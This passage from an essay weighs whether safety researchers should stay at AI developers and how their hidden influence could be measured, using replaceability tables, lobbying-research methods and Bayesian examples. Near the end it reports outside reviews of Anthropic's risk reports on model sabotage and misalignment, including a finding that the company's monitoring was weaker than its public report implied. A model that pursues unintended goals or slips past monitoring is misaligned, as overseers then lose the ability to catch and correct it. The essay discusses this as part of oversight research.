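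Ellen directed much of his criticism at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that listed jobs at these companies. A staff member replied that working at one could be the best step for some readers, even in roles outside safety. Another commenter asked whether such recommendations made the companies look better than they deserved. Ellen wanted advisers to stop recommending these jobs, so that a whole community of potential recruits would hear the same warning. One refusal might change nothing, but a company would find it harder to replace a hundred people who refused.

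### Who would fill the vacancy

The standard reply to Ellen is that somebody else would take the job. One commenter on his essay expected that person to be less skilled and less worried about safety. The company would still use safety work in its publicity, only slightly less effectively, and would have lost someone who might have changed her colleagues' minds. The commenter thought the same reasoning could justify taking a job that makes models more capable. Colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's fears as part of her job more easily than they can dismiss an engineer's.

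This argument from replaceability concerns what a person adds compared with her successor. Suppose, using invented figures, a researcher's work would do 10 units of good by making models safer and 6 units of harm by helping the company sell them and build the next one.

| If she refuses the job | Good lost | Harm avoided | What she would add by taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fills it | 10 | 6 | +4 |
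| An equally able but less worried person does 8 of good and 6 of harm | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| A less able person does 7 of good and 2 of harm | 3 | 4 | −1 |

In the last case, she should refuse the job even though her work would do more good than harm, because her skill mostly helps the product. People often use replaceability to excuse the harm they do and forget that it also reduces the good they can take credit for. It also weakens the threat to leave, since a researcher who says the company would easily replace her can't also expect executives to listen because they fear losing her.

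Companies don't always replace staff who leave. OpenAI closed the Superalignment team when its leaders resigned in 2024, although it might have closed the team anyway. The engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed had seen some refused work given to someone else and some dropped. To estimate replaceability, a researcher would have to follow many departures and record who took over each job and what powers they had. None of the organisational studies did this for safety staff.

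The answer also depends on how many like-minded people a company already has. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff. He thinks one more person at Anthropic makes much less difference to which safety measures it adopts, because many people there would already try to introduce reasonable ones. His argument for the ten therefore gives little support to a two-hundredth person.

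He has talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employers were not cautious enough. In his experience, most found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and most did not criticise the company directly afterwards. Another commenter counted about six people who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. Both accounts could be accurate, since other people can count only the public departures.

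### Saving credibility for later

Insiders sometimes say they are saving their credibility for when it will matter most. This can be sensible, because someone who objects to every launch becomes easy to ignore. A whistleblower may also get only one chance, since her managers can keep sensitive information from her afterwards even if the law protects her job.

The danger for an employee who stays in order to act later is that she never does. A commenter on Ellen's essay argued that nobody had blown the whistle because current models were not yet dangerous enough. He expected people to risk their freedom and fortunes once a model threatened everyone. Ellen replied that by then the companies would be too powerful to restrain. The moment to act may also be hard to recognise. Evidence that alarms an expert can look ambiguous to a politician, and senior staff may be the only ones who see it.

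Suppose there is a 60% chance that a researcher recognises the critical launch, a 70% chance that she still has access to the relevant information, and an 80% chance that she is still willing to act. If these chances are independent, the chance that she will use her credibility at the right time is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%. To justify the wait, her later objection would have to be about three times as effective as one she could make today.

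Credibility may also grow with use. A researcher who correctly warns that a safeguard will fail gains credibility, though she would lose some by raising a false alarm. Milliken's interviewees feared that colleagues would label them troublemakers, which gives some support to the idea that objections use up goodwill. But Battilana and Casciaro found that change agents did better when colleagues came to them for advice, and it is hard to earn that position by keeping one's judgement to oneself. Neither study followed people who had saved an objection for years to see whether they ever made it.

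### Being heard in time

People who leave can't count on anyone listening either. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that more senior people had given warnings like Coxon's at least four times since 2023. Lichtenberg attributes the different reaction to Coxon's warning mainly to its reach and the political climate, since the argument was much the same. If we count only those warnings and Coxon's, at most one in five drew this reaction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that AI chief executives increased public attention by calling for a slowdown, so Coxon was not solely responsible for it.

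Insiders' successes are uncertain too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety researchers with persuading companies to devote significant computing power to alignment. It gives no figures, and the Superalignment team's experience shows that a company can announce a commitment of computing power without delivering it. Insiders in government had clearer results, including President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but President Trump cancelled that order.

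How soon people expect superintelligence affects which of these records they find more encouraging. Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI UK, takes hope from the movement to abolish slavery in Britain, which formed its main committee in 1787, ended the slave trade in 1807 and needed about three more decades to abolish slavery itself. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years can't wait that long, but most of the internal methods are slow too. Peter Grant's hiring effort at the bank took 30 years, and even the surgical residents at Advent needed most of a year.

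Organisational research can therefore help with some of these disagreements. There is fairly good evidence that managers resist requests that demand a lot of the organisation and that objecting can damage a person's standing, and weaker evidence that insiders' judgement gradually shifts. This research can also show how long a method usually takes, but estimating how much time is available requires research on AI.

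### Complicity

Two researchers could agree on all these facts and still make different choices. Suppose both know that if they refuse to write the safety report for a reckless launch, a colleague will write the same report on the same day. One may write it because refusing would change nothing. The other may refuse because she doesn't want to be complicit, that is, to share responsibility for something she thinks is wrong by helping with it.

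The first researcher might say that her colleague cares more about having a clear conscience than about the people at risk. The second might answer that almost anyone in a harmful business could excuse themselves by saying that someone else would do the job if they left. They may also disagree about honesty. If a researcher gives cheerful interviews about her work and never mentions that she thinks the race is reckless, listeners may conclude that the experts have things under control. Some people would call this normal discretion for an employee, while others would say she is misleading the public about a danger to their lives.

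Many arguments about leaving are hard to settle because they combine facts and values. Ellen said he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take these jobs. His reason is partly practical, since less talented people would help the companies less and the public might trust them less. He also didn't want the AI safety community to condone what the companies were doing, and evidence about who fills the vacancies wouldn't remove that objection.

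## How to judge influence that leaves no public record

A researcher who stays at an AI developer because she thinks she makes it safer needs a way to check whether she does. Her counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her. If she quietly talks an executive out of a reckless launch, the public sees no launch, just as it would if he had never planned one.

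Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 shows how little evidence outsiders have for judging internal influence. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. The published text doesn't show whether an employee who checked the report fought to get this doubt into the private version, whether someone wanted it in the public version too and lost, or whether nobody said anything.

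### Why sincere people misjudge their influence

An insider who believes she has influence can feel better about her salary and long hours, so she has a reason to believe it whether or not it is true. The people she tries to influence also have motives that can bias their accounts. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews how political scientists study lobbyists, who also do much of their work in private. Lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against them. Politicians often insist that nobody influenced them. An AI executive may instead want to say that his safety staff changed his mind, because it makes him look more responsible.

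Companies make claims of this kind about themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had played a "key role" in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. He said the company had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. He may well be right, but he was defending the company's record, and legislators and campaigners could claim key roles too. Even if Anthropic's role was decisive, the claim doesn't show whether its policy staff persuaded Amodei to support the bill or only carried out what he had already decided.

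Several people can each truthfully claim full credit for the same result. Suppose an evaluator, a lawyer and a product manager all object to a launch, and executives postpone it by four weeks. If it took all three to persuade them, each can correctly say that there would have been no delay without her, and their claims add up to 12 weeks. If any one of them would have been enough, each person's counterfactual influence is zero, because the other two would have won the delay anyway. Giving each a third of the credit makes the shares add up to four weeks, but a person's share doesn't measure what would change if she left.

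Interviewees can also mislead researchers without meaning to. Dür notes that they forget, read what they know now back into the past, and connect unrelated events into a story. An evaluator who raised ten concerns will probably remember the one that came just before a delay. People who decide they have no influence also tend to leave, so a researcher who visits a year later will mostly meet those who think they have some. Confidentiality prevents many of them from giving details that would let anyone check their accounts.

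How busy people are is weak evidence of how much influence they have. An executive may never suggest shortening the tests because he knows how the evaluators would react. Dür's example is European farm policy, where officials probably anticipate the farm lobbies' reaction to any proposed reform, so the lobbies can have a lot of influence without doing much. Lobbyists also campaign partly to keep their own members happy, and a safety researcher may write her tenth memo on a subject mainly to satisfy her conscience.

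### Three ways to measure a lobbyist

The simplest method is to ask people who is influential. This can pick up private influence that no document records, but it measures people's reputation for influence. In studies of European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of the campaign groups. Expert observers may just repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful. When Dür and two colleagues later examined dozens of European proposals, they found that business groups had been less successful than citizens' groups. At an AI developer, people surveyed this way might well name the researcher whose posts about extinction everyone has read, and overlook the engineer who decides what the monitoring system records.

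A second method, called preference attainment, compares what people wanted with what they got. One version that Dür describes takes the distance between a group's ideal outcome and the government's initial position, then subtracts the distance between that ideal and the final position:

influence = |ideal − initial| − |ideal − final|

If an evaluator wants six weeks of testing, the executives plan two and they settle on four, her score is |6 − 2| − |6 − 4|, or two weeks. We can calculate this without knowing what she said to whom. But if a shortage of chips would have delayed the launch by two weeks anyway, she had no influence. The score can also be too low. If the sales team was pushing to cancel the tests and she kept the original two weeks, the formula gives her zero, although without her there would have been no testing. Dür calls this problem counteractive lobbying. To measure her real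 influence, we would have to replace the initial position with what would have happened without her, which we don't know.

Counting wins also ignores that some matter far more than others. A group that succeeds on only 20% of issues may have won all the ones it cared about. The same could be true of a safety team, or it could win 80% of its requests and lose the two that mattered.

The third method is process tracing, in which researchers reconstruct each step between a cause and its supposed effect. In the evaluator's case, they would establish what she wanted, whom she told, how those people responded, whether the decision reflected her request and how satisfied she was with it. They can consider rival explanations and ask awkward follow-up questions. But if the crucial step was an unrecorded conversation in a corridor, they will find a gap and may wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

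Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so he recommends combining methods. In one combination, researchers ask the person herself, then ask other key people about her, then do their own process tracing. This takes much longer, and there is no rule for what to conclude when the results conflict. It would still clearly improve on the interviews with tempered radicals, in most of which researchers stopped after the first step.

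### Hoops and smoking guns

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished evidence that can only disprove a claim from evidence that can only support it. This distinction can be applied to an evaluator's claim that her objection delayed a launch.

In a hoop test, researchers look for something that should be there if the claim is true. Here, the evaluator must have raised her objection before the executives decided. If they decided on Monday and first heard from her on Tuesday, her claim fails. If she objected in time, the claim survives but isn't much stronger, since people object before many decisions they don't affect.

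A smoking-gun test is a search for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as a message from the chief executive saying that he had intended to launch until he read her results. Such a message would nearly settle the matter, but its absence means little because chief executives seldom write such things down. Sceptics often mistake that absence for disproof, and insiders often mistake having objected in time for proof.

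Bayes' theorem shows how much each piece of evidence should change our minds. Let the prior probability that the evaluator made a difference be 0.3. Insiders often claim privately to have succeeded, so assume there is a 0.8 chance that she would say so if she did matter and a 0.5 chance if she didn't. Once she makes the claim, the probability becomes:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 0.41

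A memo dated before the decision and containing similar proposals, such as the same delay and the same extra test, is rarer. If the chance of finding one is 0.4 when she influenced the decision and 0.05 when she didn't, finding it raises the probability that she did from 0.3 to 0.12 / 0.155, or about 0.77. All the numbers are illustrative, including those for the hoop test in the first row of the table.

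| Evidence | Chance of finding it if she mattered | Chance if she did not | Probability she mattered, if found | Probability she mattered, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She objected before the decision | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| She privately claims success | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| A dated memo anticipates the decision | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.6 for the private claim and 8 for the memo. If three colleagues independently made such claims on her behalf, they would multiply the odds by 1.6³, or about 4, which is half as much as the memo does. If they had all heard the story from her, their claims would add almost nothing.

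But the memo is easy to overrate. If someone writes 20 memos proposing different things, and each has a 5% chance of matching a decision by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If we search all 20 and find a match, the probability that she had influence rises only from 0.3 to about 0.34. So a reviewer has to see every memo she wrote, not only the ones that matched. She could also have proposed something because she had heard it was coming. The evidence is much stronger if executives adopted an odd detail from her memo that nobody else had proposed.

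The conclusion also depends on the prior. A reader who gives insiders in general a 0.05 chance of changing a launch should give this insider only about 0.3 after seeing the memo. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same file and still disagree about whether she probably made a difference. To settle on a reasonable prior, they would need to know how often safety staff change launches, and nobody has collected those figures.

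### Writing it down beforehand

A researcher can gather better evidence of her own influence than an outsider could if, before each decision, she records what she is asking for and how likely executives are to do it with and without her objection. Suppose she objects to 20 launches, and her forecasts add up to four expected delays if she had kept quiet. If the executives delay nine, either her objections helped or she underestimated how cautious the executives were. To help tell which, she can make the same forecasts about launches she stays out of. If those turn out about right, it is more likely that her objections caused the five extra delays.

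Better still, when she has more minor complaints than she has time to raise, she could toss a coin to decide which ones to raise. Suppose managers fix six of the ten she raises and two of the ten she doesn't. That gap is large, but chance alone would produce one at least as large, in either direction, about one time in six. Nobody should toss a coin over a flaw that could seriously hurt people, so this method can measure her influence only on less serious problems.

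If colleagues learn that a safety employee is keeping private notes on who resisted what, they may stop being frank with her, and she relies on their frankness to know what is going on. If someone sues the company over an accident, the plaintiff may be able to demand the notes, and a sentence like "they will probably ignore this" would look very bad in court. She could get into legal trouble herself if she destroys the notes once she expects a lawsuit. But a dated warning to her manager would help her if she later had to prove that the company dismissed her for giving it.

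Taking the notes home is also risky, because the company may treat that as a leak. A partial solution is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one comma in the file gives a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The researcher leaves her memo on the company's computers and deposits only the hash with a third party, who records the date. Years later, anyone who has the memo can recalculate the hash and confirm that she hasn't changed her forecast since then.

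The hash is useless if the company deletes the memo. It also doesn't stop her from depositing 20 hashes and later producing only the memo that came true, so the third party has to keep a complete numbered list. She should still get permission, because a company that is already suspicious of her may not care that the hash reveals nothing.

Giving a lawyer or a nonprofit the memo itself would protect it from deletion, but the legal risk is much greater. American law allows an employee to give trade secrets to a lawyer in confidence if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law, which doesn't cover wanting to know whether her career has been worthwhile. Sealing the memo in an envelope offers limited protection, because a court can order someone to open it, and an existing document doesn't generally become privileged just because a lawyer has it. An arrangement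 that the company had agreed to in advance would avoid most of these problems and show that the company was willing to let somebody check.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

Hirschman's account of staying inside harmful organisations included no criterion for when to leave, and an insider who waits until she feels useless may never leave. She could instead set a test while she is still fairly calm, such as making six substantial requests over a year and leaving if too few succeed.

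Choosing the number is harder than it sounds. Suppose each request has a 40% chance of success if she has real influence and a 10% chance if she has none, because the company sometimes makes sensible changes on its own.

| Rule | Chance of leaving if she has influence | Chance of leaving if she has none |
|---|---|---|
| Leave if no request succeeds | 5% | 53% |
| Leave if fewer than two succeed | 23% | 89% |

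Under the gentler rule, nearly half of the people with no influence would stay in their jobs for another year. Under the stricter rule, most of the people with no influence would leave, but so would almost a quarter of those who were doing some good. Which mistake is worse depends on what she thinks she could do elsewhere and on how much harm her work does by helping the company.

She could make the test too easy without noticing, by choosing requests that managers were going to grant anyway. A friend outside the company could guard against this by asking, before the year starts, which of the six requests the company would least like to accept. Confidentiality limits what she can tell the friend, but a description like "a delay that costs money" may be enough. A test based on ordinary requests reveals little about how executives would respond in an emergency, so she needs a separate condition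 for that, such as leaving if the company releases a model after its own evaluators have advised against it in writing.

Telling her manager about the test makes her threat to leave more credible, as Hirschman would expect. It could also sound like an ultimatum, or encourage the manager to grant two trivial requests in December. Keeping it secret avoids both problems, but then nobody will notice if she moves the deadline.

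### Exit interviews and court documents

Exit interviews are a poor source on influence, because a departing employee who wants a good reference and still owns shares in the company has little reason to be candid. An independent interviewer could wait six months, ask the former employee which decisions she changed, and then ask her old manager the same questions separately. The interviewer should give people who stayed the same interview, or the answers will mostly describe disappointment.

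Legally, permission to criticise a company is different from permission to describe its confidential decisions. Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement clauses against people who raise safety concerns doesn't release them from every duty of confidentiality. The interviewer would need the company's consent or have to stick to vague questions. Managers may also talk less openly to a colleague if they expect her to describe the conversation to an interviewer after she leaves.

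Courts can force companies to hand over records of things interviewees won't discuss. Lawsuits against American tobacco companies eventually put millions of internal documents into public archives, some of them decades old. Similar lawsuits against AI developers could uncover the smoking-gun evidence that process tracing needs, such as an early draft of a launch decision with an evaluator's comments. If any of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 went to court, some of the company's records on their work might become public.

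But court records share the bias of the newspaper cases, because nobody sues over a disaster that an evaluator prevented. Lawyers pick the documents that help their side, and a settlement may keep the rest secret. The evidence also tends to come out years after the people involved had to decide whether to stay. And the prospect of a lawsuit changes what people write down. If company lawyers tell staff to raise worries only in conversation, there will be fewer dated memos to find, and executives will find it easier to forget what staff told them.

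### Reviewers with confidential access

An outside reviewer can examine records that a company won't publish, while the people involved still remember what happened. To review Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts and got further evidence from the company in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result.

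In October 2026, METR published a review of what Anthropic's August Risk Report said about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than even perfect reasoning from the public report would suggest.

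The examples also show safety work that would normally stay hidden. Someone at Anthropic put unflattering evidence into the internal report, where executives and many colleagues were meant to see it. This suggests that staff could be candid inside the company, but we can't tell from it whether anyone improved the monitoring as a result.

The review was fairly light and based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Jurkovic and colleagues could say all this openly, which helps readers judge how far to trust the result.

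Outside reviewers can document their influence better than employees can. METR's original review found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR (2026) published that review with an updated one and an appendix explaining how the two differed, so anyone can compare METR's objections with what Anthropic later changed. An employee who had asked for the same changes in comments on a draft would have left no public trace, and METR may be getting credit for changes that safety staff had wanted for months.

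Deeper access gave METR more evidence that it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and share its main conclusions about risk. METR's accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

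Readers must take much of this on trust. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, partly because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Her argument applies even more strongly to judgements about influence, because nobody can rerun the meeting at which an executive changed his mind, whereas a second team could at least retest the same model.

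The reviewers may also be too close to the people they are judging. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's, and specified that evaluators should not own shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like that would probably have to decline the audit.

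This is a serious problem for a reviewer who has to decide whether a friend's last three years at the company achieved anything. The reviews still have some value, since METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic. Reviewers from outside the field would have fewer friends at the company, but they might not recognise which technical change was important.

Employees also take risks, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made them warier of evaluators. Before asking employees about their influence, a reviewer should get the company to state in writing which records employees may share. Even then, some staff will probably make their frankest remarks where six outsiders can't read them.

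No reviewer has yet published a study of how much influence safety staff have. Dür describes a design that would suit such a study. In a large American study of lobbying, researchers picked lobbyists at random and asked each which issue they had worked on most recently, so that they couldn't choose the one they were proudest of. This gave the researchers 98 issues. They then found out who else was active on each issue and what they wanted. They found that a group's money was a weak predictor of success.

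A reviewer inside an AI developer could do the same with 30 safety staff, then use drafts, messages and separate interviews to trace what happened to each issue. If staff had changed the outcome in nine of the 30 cases, the true rate could be from about 15% to 50%. That range is wide, but the company could publish it without revealing any secrets. The study would miss launches that executives never proposed because they knew the evaluators would object.
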